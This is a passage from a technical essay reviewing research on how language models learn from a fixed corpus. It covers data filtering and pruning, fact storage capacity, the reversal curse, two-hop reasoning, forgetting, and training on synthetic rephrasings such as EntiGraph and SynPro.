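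For language models, too, the best filter becomes less strict as compute increases. In the experiments on matching text to tests, it kept the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ operations and, by extrapolation, the top 30% at 10²³. This trend appeared even without repetition, so larger models also seem better able to learn from varied text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 50% and 2% of it. They trained each model for many epochs to find the lowest loss it could reach. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions, but a model with 15 million parameters still did better on most of the filtered versions.

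Mohri and colleagues also added extra web pages with the words in random order, and with enough training a large model (330 million parameters) usually did better with them than without. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words occur together. A large model can probably learn to recognise such pages and keep what it learns from them separate, whereas a small model has too little capacity to do this.

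However, filtering will remain useful for some time. The team estimates that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their raw crawl would overtake training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. Their comparison may also favour the raw text, because they used weight decay of at most 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that larger models trained on 200 million tokens did best with a weight decay of 3.2. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, so the models trained on filtered text probably suffered most from weak regularisation.

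*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result for German. A model with 350 million parameters answered 14.2% of questions correctly after training on high-quality text repeated about three times, compared with 9.1% after training on a random selection without repetition. The two findings are compatible because three epochs do little harm, and the filtered sets in the other experiment were repeated for far more. When the best text is very scarce, a looser filter works better. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), relaxing the filter consistently gave better results than repeating the top 1% of the text, which contained only 26 million tokens.

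A classifier therefore seems to help mainly by discarding bad pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and recommends using small, excellent collections mainly to train the classifier, because such collections lack the variety a model needs.

### Pruning and the power law

Under a power law, error falls slowly as examples are added, which suggests that most of the added examples are redundant. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* whether *pruning* the redundant examples could make error fall exponentially with the number kept, meaning that each additional batch of the same size would cut the error by the same factor.

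They analysed a very simple learner that has to find a dividing line between two classes of points. Points far from the line are easy to classify and say little about exactly where it runs. Points close to it are hard and informative. With random examples, error falls in inverse proportion to their number. Keeping only the hardest examples can make it fall exponentially, under three conditions:

- There must be plenty of data to start with. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because the learner needs the basics first.
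- Pruning must become stricter as the original dataset grows. Keeping a fixed fraction, such as the hardest 20%, brings the power law back.
- The measure of difficulty must be nearly perfect. If the line used to judge difficulty is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of the examples eventually brings no benefit. At 20 degrees off, the minimum is 46%.

Experiments with image classifiers showed the predicted pattern over a limited range. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most existing measures of difficulty worked poorly, and the best made it possible to discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

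The results for language models are much weaker. *When Less is More* (2023) reports that the best of three measures for selecting text kept the passages that an existing model predicted neither very well nor very badly. Training on this middle half of the text lowered *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, by 0.97% compared with training on all of it, a fall in loss of about 0.01. The other two measures, one of which Sorscher and colleagues had used on images, did no better than discarding text at random. No experiment described here shows exponential improvement for language models.

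Even perfect pruning would not produce unlimited returns from a fixed corpus. The exponential curve relates error to the number of examples kept, and moving further along it requires selecting from a larger original dataset, which is impossible when the corpus is fixed.

### Errors, contradictions and copied falsehoods

Fluent, educational text can still be wrong. Suppose a fraction *q* of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and the model assigns that answer probability *p*. The model's average loss on the answer is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Training only to predict text therefore teaches a model to repeat a falsehood as often as its sources do.

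Copying can make a wrong answer more common in the text than the right one. If three authors independently give the right answer and one wrong page has 20 copies, 87% of the answers are wrong. Deduplication reduces this to 25%, but only if the copies are similar enough for the program to recognise. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each of its 96 snapshots, so a page that stayed online could still appear in all 96.

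A filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the right ones. Suppose 70 pages are right and 30 are wrong. A filter that keeps half of the right pages and a fifth of the wrong ones leaves 35 right and 6 wrong, raising the share of right pages from 70% to 85%. A filter that judges only style might keep the same fraction of both, leaving the share at 70%. Mohri and colleagues used a model to check Common Crawl pages against exam questions in four subjects and found few direct contradictions. Medical genetics had the lowest ratio of supporting to refuting pages, at about 12 to 1.

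*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models do better than copy the frequencies of solutions in their training text. The text contained thousands of mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one or more wrong ones. In the first version, the errors were random. The table shows the probability that a model with 86 million parameters assigned to the correct solution, as a share of the total for the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. It also shows the share the model would assign by copying frequencies.

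| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share from copying frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

The model was partly robust to random errors, much as averaging can cancel the separate mistakes of many authors, but its accuracy still fell as errors increased.

In the second version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the model did not prefer the right one, and neither did models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution for 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so for 90%. There was some preference for the right solution when a different false rule altered only the first multiplication, so it is unclear which consistent errors prevent models from favoring right solutions.

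These were small models trained on artificial problems, where the correct answer follows from the question. A date of birth can't be worked out that way, so a model may be even less able to reject a wrong one. So for a system that rereads a fixed corpus, the fourth premise, that errors do not accumulate, is least secure for mistakes that its sources share.

### Whether selection can continue without bound

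There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to choose which pages of an *n*-page corpus to train on. This number is finite, so one selection is best for any given training method and test, and further selection cannot improve on it. Selection also cannot add a fact that no page states or implies.

A system might try to approach the best selection itself, as in the third premise, by using its growing understanding to judge its own text and then training on what it keeps. The experiments above suggest that the gains would shrink. As a model grows, the best filter becomes looser, until keeping nearly everything works best.

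Current quality filters also depend partly on information from outside the text they filter. FineWeb-Edu relied on Llama 3, which had already been trained on a far larger corpus and on human feedback. DCLM chose the examples for its classifier by testing candidates against benchmarks. A system confined to an encyclopedia would have to develop its own standard of quality, and where the encyclopedia is consistently wrong, that standard could favour the errors.

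## Storing, combining and retaining what has been read

Even a clean and truthful corpus is of limited use to a system that cannot combine its contents. The second premise of the rereading argument is that a system can combine facts from different places into conclusions that no single author wrote down. To do this, a model has to store the separate facts, find them when it needs them, connect them, and keep them as it continues learning. Most experiments on these steps use invented facts, because a model cannot have learned them, or the answers to questions about them, anywhere else.

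### How many facts fit in a model

Everything a model remembers from training has to fit in its parameters. To measure how much fits, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of fictitious people. They drew each name at random from 160 million possibilities. They drew the other details (gender, date and city of birth, university, subject and employer) from about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. The number of bits that a model has learned about *N* people is then roughly

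*K* = *N*[(log₂ *N*₀ − *ℓ*<sub>name</sub>) + (log₂ *S*₀ − *ℓ*<sub>details</sub>)]

Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names, *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and each *ℓ* is the model's average loss, in bits, on that part of a biography. A model that guesses the details at random has a loss of log₂ *S*₀ on them and counts as having learned nothing about them. A perfect model has no loss on the details, but it cannot predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on the name is log₂ *N*. With ten million people, a perfect model has learned 4 bits per name and 47.6 bits of details per person, or 516 million bits in all.

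Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design, compared with about 1 bit when each fact appeared only 100 times. At the higher rate, storing ten million biographies takes a model of about 260 million parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of English text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried exactly 704 bits and contained no pattern to learn. As they added sequences, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences. The average across models was about 3.6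 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different set of networks that memorised random labels. All these figures are lower limits, since a better training method might let a model store more.

These rates roughly indicate how large a model would have to be to hold an encyclopedia. English Wikipedia has over 5 billion words, according to Pew Research Center (2026), or about 30 billion characters. Chinchilla needed 0.67 bits per character on web pages, and Cover and King's bettors needed 1.3, so the full text is about 20 to 39 billion bits. The facts alone take up less room. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which total about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of facts. At that density, Wikipedia would contain at most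 3.4 billion bits of facts.

| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia word for word | 20 to 39 billion | 6 to 11 billion |
| Its facts, each seen 1,000 times | 3.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Its facts, each seen 100 times | 3.4 billion | 3.4 billion |

The estimate for facts is very uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation that a model trained for 100 passes on Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of it. But the largest models probably have room for Wikipedia's text.

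Language models cannot store all the text on the web. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At four characters per token and 0.67 bits per character, that is about 54 bits of text per parameter, 15 times as much as Morris and colleagues' models could store. Such a model has to keep general patterns and drop most of the details. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, the models memorised less about each passage and predicted held-out text better.

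Useless text in the corpus can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, and the useful facts appeared 100 times each. The models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. When the useful passages carried a label, similar to a website's name, the models stored half as much. They learned without being told that the label marked useful text.

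A model of fixed size can hold only a limited number of bits, whether they come from the text or from its own conclusions. It therefore cannot accumulate knowledge without limit unless it grows or stores information outside its parameters.

### Finding a fact again

A model can recite a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. In an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, containing the same facts in different words and order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

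To find out why, the researchers tested which details a simple classifier could read from the model's internal state at each point in a biography. With one version per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until just before the employer's name was due. The model had learned that a certain birth date, birthplace and university were followed by a certain company, but it had not linked the company to the person, so it failed to recall the company when a question gave only the person's name. With five shuffled versions, the classifier could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. The order of the details varied between versions, so the name was the only reliable cue.

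Repeating the single version more often did not help. One model with 682 million parameters saw the biographies 1,350 times and still failed on the people it had not practised on. An encyclopedia often states a minor fact only once, so more epochs only repeat the same wording. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recall improved up to about 20 exposures to the same text and then fell sharply as the model overfitted. Paraphrases prevented the fall, although their advantage depended on how much other text the model saw in each training step.

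A model that has learned a fact can still fail to retrieve it when the question is worded differently. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with invented countries and capitals. One model first saw 1,000 capitals only in plain statements such as "The capital of A is B". Another saw the same capitals in that form and four others, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both models then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements. Both completed the plain statement correctly more than 99% of the time. When they had to complete a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first model never gave the right answer and the second gave it 97.7% of the time.

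The first model had stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues took its internal state from just before the answer to a plain statement and inserted it at the same point in a list entry, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Without this insertion, accuracy stayed at 0% even after four times as much training on the new capitals. But earlier practice with entries like "Capital of A: B" helped, even if the entries gave currencies instead of capitals or paired every country with the wrong capital, so the practice helped by teaching the model how to respond to the format.

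This is some of the clearer evidence for the third premise in its weaker sense, that better understanding makes the next reading more productive. Two models read the same text, and the better-prepared one could do far more with it afterwards. But the advantage was narrow. On "X's capital is", which resembled none of the practised forms, that model was right only 16.5% of the time.

Larger models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated facts the models had not stored from facts they had stored but could not recall directly. In the best models, recall was now the main problem. When models wrote out their thoughts before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts. So a model can use some of what it learns from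 its text only if it does more computation when it answers.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models do not infer the reverse of a fact during training, although this is one of the simplest inferences. For example, a model trained on the statement that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* does not infer that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne.

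Researchers invented 30 facts that put a name before its description and 30 that put the description first, then paraphrased each one 30 times without changing the order. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, further on these sentences and asked it about each fact in both directions.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
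| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that fails to produce the exact name might still have learned something, so the researchers also checked the probability it gave to the right name. On average, this was no higher than for a random name from the same set. Including other facts in both orders, as examples of reversal, did not help, and neither did different training settings, smaller models or a dataset of 40,000 examples. Yet models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they can make the inference but do not apply it to what they are learning.

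The training procedure explains most of this. When the text reads "A is B", training raises the probability of B after A but never requires the model to predict A after B. In line with this, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models answer reversed questions only if training has made them predict A as well. Even then, models seem to store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact.

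For real facts, the effect shows up when one direction is much more common in print. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the child in 33% of those cases. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on.

Changing the training can reduce the reversal curse without adding information to the corpus. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts only the next token, with GLM, which also learns to fill in gaps. On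 one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-token prediction and changed only the mixture of training examples, which raised a small model's score from near zero to 50%.

A February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists the reversal curse among the basic failures of language models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reversed questions were among those where writing out the reasoning helped most. A model that cannot recall a son directly from his mother's name can perhaps list likely sons and check each one by recalling his mother.

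### Connecting two facts

Reversing a fact involves only one sentence, but a *two-hop question* needs two facts, the first of which supplies the cue for the second. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) built 693 invented chains of this kind. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the question is where Russ's spouse was born.

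For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o, on the two-hop questions for those 243 chains. The models knew the separate facts and usually answered correctly if they could first write out the connecting step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss for two of the models, and it was about the same on the right answers as on answers taken at random from other questions.

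In further experiments with Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on where the facts had appeared.

| Where the model met the two facts | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| In separate documents during fine-tuning | At chance |
| In the same document during fine-tuning | Above chance |
| Together in the prompt, among unrelated facts | Above chance |
| One in pretraining, the other in fine-tuning | About 20% correct |

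In the last case, the researchers taught the model an invented fact, such as a fictitious person's favourite programming language, and asked about something real, such as who created that language. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts, so the 20% result understates how well it combined the facts it did know. The result also shows that models can sometimes combine separately learned facts in a single step. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real fact made such a difference.

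One proposed explanation is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose layer 20 links Russ to Hay and layer 10 links Hay to Showing. By the time the model has identified Hay, it has already passed layer 10. If facts were stored in random layers, though, about half of all pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be near 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the marriages into the lower layers only and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still could not connect them.

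They suspect that the cue is the problem, much as in the reversal curse. The model learns "Hay" as an answer when it reads about Russ and as a cue when it reads about Hay's birthplace, and it may represent the name differently in these two roles internally. This fits earlier studies that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, in which models often identified the connecting person or thing but their later layers failed to use it.

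Writing down the intermediate answer avoids both obstacles. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model reads it as ordinary input, and the next pass starts again from the lowest layer. A model that writes out its steps can take as many passes as the problem needs.

Newer models can do more in a single pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests models on questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Few people would have had reason to write down the answers. Without any written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the later Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The third hop lowered Gemini's accuracy by nearly half and Opus 4's by more than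 three quarters.

This ability seems to appear late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), another paper in the series, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It then gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements, each stating that a different person was born in the same year as one of the first three. Every model was right at least 99% of the time when asked for one of the stated years. None reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing when asked for the birth year of one of the other three people, even though all the facts were in the prompt. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as the largest of these models, did better than chance on Balesni and colleagues' questions with the facts in the prompt, but it had trained on 15 trillion tokens.

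### Inferring a hidden rule from scattered documents

Models do combine some kinds of information across documents during ordinary training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether a model could work out something that no training document states but that many documents together imply. In one of its five tasks, each training document gave only the distance between a known city and the same unnamed city, identified by a code. After training, the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, and could use this to answer other questions about it.

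In some cases this worked even though the same model failed to find the answer with the training examples in its prompt. Two-hop questions show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. Models often failed, and smaller ones were especially unreliable when the hidden rule was complex.

The likely reason for the difference is that next-token training rewards a conclusion only if it helps to predict the corpus. Treating the coded city as Paris improves the model's predictions on every document that mentions the code, so training pushes the model towards that conclusion. Connecting Russ's marriage to Hay's birthplace improves no predictions unless some document mentions both. Most of the conclusions that "no single author wrote down" are never used in the corpus, so training does not push the model to find them.

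The same sort of inference might offer some protection against errors. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models came to learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after further training examples that agreed with the reliable sources. A model could learn to discount a bad source if the rest of the corpus contradicts it often enough, but this doesn't help if the whole corpus repeats the same mistake.

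### Forgetting

A model stores all its knowledge in the same set of parameters, so learning one thing can overwrite another. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network can lose an old skill almost completely while it learns a new one, a problem they call *catastrophic forgetting*.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After learning all twenty, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if each fact had been taught as a single repeated statement, compared with 46% if each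 had been taught through 24 varied examples.

A second experiment contradicted the natural explanation, which is that a model retains a fact better when it learns it from varied examples. The researchers taught the model one fact in one of the two styles, then ten more facts in either style. The table shows how many questions about the original fact the model could still answer.

| Original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
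|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The amount of damage done by the later training mattered, while how the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Drilling a single sentence did a great deal of damage, which is another drawback of repeating the same words when a system rereads a text.

Much of the forgetting was a loss of access to information the model still partly retained. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, but it still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it. It typically kept 69% of the initial increase in log probability. The retained information might make a fact quicker to relearn, though the experiment did not test that.

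The standard remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. This is easier with a fixed corpus than with a stream of news, because all the old text is still available. Training for repeated epochs is itself a form of replay, since the model sees each passage again before it has trained for long without it. This may partly explain why Chai and Xiong got worse results when they repeated each portion of a text several times before moving on.

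Replay protects only what is written down, however. A conclusion the system draws and learns on its own is not in the corpus, so it does not come back with the next epoch unless the system records it and adds it to the material for review. Reviewing all recorded conclusions after each new one would soon take too much computation. A million conclusions would require about 500 billion readings, so a practical system could review only a sample.

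### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare and colleagues, found that networks trained with standard methods on long series of tasks eventually learned new tasks hardly better than very simple networks did. Many of the networks' units stopped responding to any input, and others became near-copies of one another, which left less variety for training to work with.

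One remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random values, and networks that used it kept learning for as long as researchers tested them. Another method shrinks all the parameters slightly and adds random noise. The experiments used image classification and simulated robots, not language models, and the loss of learning ability was severe only after many tasks. A system that rereads one corpus faces the same task each time, so it may be less affected. But if its learning did slow over many passes, the cause could be the network's reduced ability to learn rather than a lack of anything more to learn from the corpus.

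Long pretraining can also make a language model perform worse after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and colleagues, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that had trained on different amounts of text. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The longer a model had pretrained, the more harm a small change to its parameters did. The researchers' theory implies that this effect can be unavoidable when the later task differs enough from pretraining, even with measures to limit it.

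This result concerns adapting a model, and the base model itself may still have been improving. It also comes from models that are small for the amount of text they were trained on. OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Springer and colleagues leave open how the choice of training method and text affects the outcome.

One way to avoid the problem is to mix in the later material from the start. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of their invented people in pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When the questions came after pretraining, it answered 9.7% correctly. The biographies were the same in both cases, so the order of training determined how much of them the model could use.

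### The cost of combining everything

The second premise is therefore only partly true. Next-token training links two facts when the link helps predict the text, but it leaves most other pairs unconnected, even when the model has learned both facts and could connect them in a few written words. The model can do this extra computation each time someone asks a question, or do it in advance by writing out its conclusions and then training on them.

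No system could write out a conclusion for every combination of things it has read. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, which form about 24.5 trillion pairs. Writing 100 tokens for each pair would take 2,450 trillion tokens, about eight times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock of text on the web. Nearly all of that text would be worthless, because most pairs of articles are unrelated, such as one on a Norwegian footballer and one on a species of moss. A system that integrates its reading therefore has to guess which facts are worth combining before it has seen what follows from them.

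## Training on text the model has written itself

A system can act on such guesses by writing them down. A model reads a document and writes new text from it, such as a paraphrase, a quiz or an account of how two people in a story are related. The developer then trains a model on this *synthetic text* together with the original.

If a model has learned only from the corpus, the text it writes contains no new facts about the world. That text can still help by stating conclusions that the model does not draw from next-token training on the corpus, such as where Russ's spouse was born in the experiments on two-hop questions. Once the training text states the answer, the model is trained to predict it like any other sentence. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the computation used to write the text makes information usable that the model being trained could not use before.

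A model trained on much other text can also add knowledge from outside the corpus when it writes. Only experiments in which the writing model was trained only on that corpus test the rereading claim directly. Such experiments are rare because a model needs a lot of training text before it can write well.

### Rephrasing web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite passages from C4 in four styles: for toddlers, like Wikipedia, in terse and difficult language, and as questions and answers. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 85 billion tokens of original text and about as much rephrased text. Adding the rephrased text raised the average score on eight general tests from 47.4% to 49.4%, whereas doubling the original text left it at 47.3%. Training also reached a given level about three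 times faster, but generating the rephrased text took about 25,000 processor-hours, compared with 6,000 to train one of the models.

Replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random worked much worse than rephrasing, so superficial variety wasn't enough. Maini and colleagues conclude that rephrased text can't give a model new knowledge, but one of their results suggests that some knowledge did come from outside the original text. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, training on rephrased text alone raised the score from 34.1% to 44.0%. They suspect that Mistral corrected false statements as it rewrote them.

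Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how a model's loss changes as the number of rephrasings in its training text grows. They started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages, the same amount of text as in their work on ensembles. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each page, about 3.7 billion tokens in total. The best model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.55 without this text and 3.41 with it. This improvement was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text, and the loss had nearly stopped falling by the 32nd version.

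Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the figure to 1.64. The researchers suggest that the model learns more because working out a detailed page from looser paraphrases is harder than the reverse, as with the chess games that put the final position first. Longer training also contributed, since the model could train on the joined documents for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When the team held the training settings fixed, the joined documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

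In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) let the model's progress guide the writing. Their method, SynPro, repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on the corpus and all the synthetic text so far, until its loss on a separate reference set stops falling.
2. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the writer, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the model in its current state.
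3. Have the writer produce new versions of the whole corpus, add them to the training text, and start again.

Researchers can estimate how useful a passage is by training a copy of the model on a reference set and measuring how far its loss on the passage falls. A large fall suggests that the model can learn some of the same things from both texts.

A model with 400 million parameters used 800 million tokens of web text to become as good as one trained on 34 billion fresh tokens. Repeating the text alone was equivalent to training on 6.6 billion fresh tokens. The share of generated questions and answers about plain facts rose from 45% to 54% between the first and last versions of the model that wrote them, apparently because the model still had gaps there. The model's progress therefore determines what it studies next, which is close to the third premise of the rereading argument. But the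 process stopped helping after three rounds.

An experiment with a larger model shows why such gains are hard to interpret.

| Training text for a model with 2 billion parameters | Average of nine tests | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, repeated | 54.5% | 39.8% | 52.1% |
| The same, with SynPro's text | 58.6% | 47.3% | 53.9% |
| 70 billion fresh tokens | 57.8% | 41.7% | 56.5% |

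Rewriting 4 billion tokens gave a better average score than 70 billion fresh tokens. The advantage was large on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday questions, but on HellaSwag, a test of continuing a passage, SynPro brought less than half the gain of fresh text. Much of the synthetic text consists of questions and answers, and the reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks, so the model probably became better at answering questions in addition to learning more from its 4 billion tokens.

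SynPro also uses an outside model to write text, though a small one with one billion parameters. Some earlier methods used far larger models. ReWire, for example, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, according to *RePro* (2025).

### Writing out the connections in a set of books

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller corpus, 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total. Further training of Llama 3 8B on these texts made it slightly worse at answering questions about them. The team therefore developed EntiGraph, which has a model list the people, places and ideas in each text and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. The generated text explicitly states connections that are scattered through the original.

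GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 for every token of source. After training on them, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books correctly without consulting them, up from 39.5%. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text and was still rising at the end. It rose much more slowly when the synthetic text simply rephrased the books. The original Llama scored higher than the trained model, at 60.4%, when it could look up relevant passages while answering.

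To explain the curve, Yang and colleagues built a toy model of a book with *V* people, places and things. The book states each possible relation from one of them to another with probability *λ*/*V*, so each has about *λ* stated relations. In every round, the system picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from the first to the second, it writes out the connection and learns it. Eventually it knows every pair that some chain joins. For a large book, the share of such pairs is

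*C* = (1 − *ρ*)², where *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = e<sup>*λ*(*ρ*−1)</sup>

Here 1 − *ρ* is the probability that a long chain starts from a given thing. It is squared because a long chain must also lead to the thing at the other end. With *λ* = 2, *ρ* is 0.20 and *C* is 0.63. A book about 1,000 things would then state about 2,000 relations and imply about 630,000 of the 999,000 possible ones. The system would not learn the other 37%, however much it wrote.

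The toy model therefore allows large gains, but only up to what one can deduce from the source. Its formula predicts that accuracy first rises in proportion to the amount of synthetic text, then with its logarithm, and finally levels off. The measurements fit the formula closely but stop before the final stage. The toy model also assumes that if one person is related to a second, and the second to a third, one can deduce how the first is related to the third. This is often false. For example, if Ann taught Ben and Ben sued Carl, little follows about Ann and Carl.

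The choice of writer matters here too, because GPT-4 may have added things that the books don't contain. Without access to the books, it answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for Llama.

In 2025, Lin, Berges and colleagues tried a broader set of study methods in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. Their system reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as a quiz, a timeline or a mnemonic, then carries them out and trains on the results. They tested it on obscure factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. After studying the relevant articles this way, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 66% of the questions correctly, about four times as many as after ordinary training on the same articles.

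They also applied the method to all of Wikipedia and generated a trillion tokens, perhaps 150 times the length of the original. The resulting model beat some models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. This is the closest anyone has come to having a model study an encyclopedia intensively, and it shows how much ordinary training leaves unlearned. But recall can improve only until the model answers every question whose answer Wikipedia states.

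### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Authors usually write down their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking. If an article reports that a bridge opened in 1890 and that its designer never saw it finished, a reader may infer that the designer had probably died by then. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues had models write out such unstated thoughts, then trained on the thoughts and the text together.

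A small model trained on mathematical web pages solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, when a stronger model wrote the thoughts. It solved only 5.7% after training on the same amount of unmodified text. In a second experiment, the model wrote several candidate thoughts of its own for each passage, and the procedure favoured those that were plausible in themselves and made the passage easier to predict. After training on the chosen thoughts, the improved model wrote new ones. A model with a billion parameters kept improving for at least three rounds.

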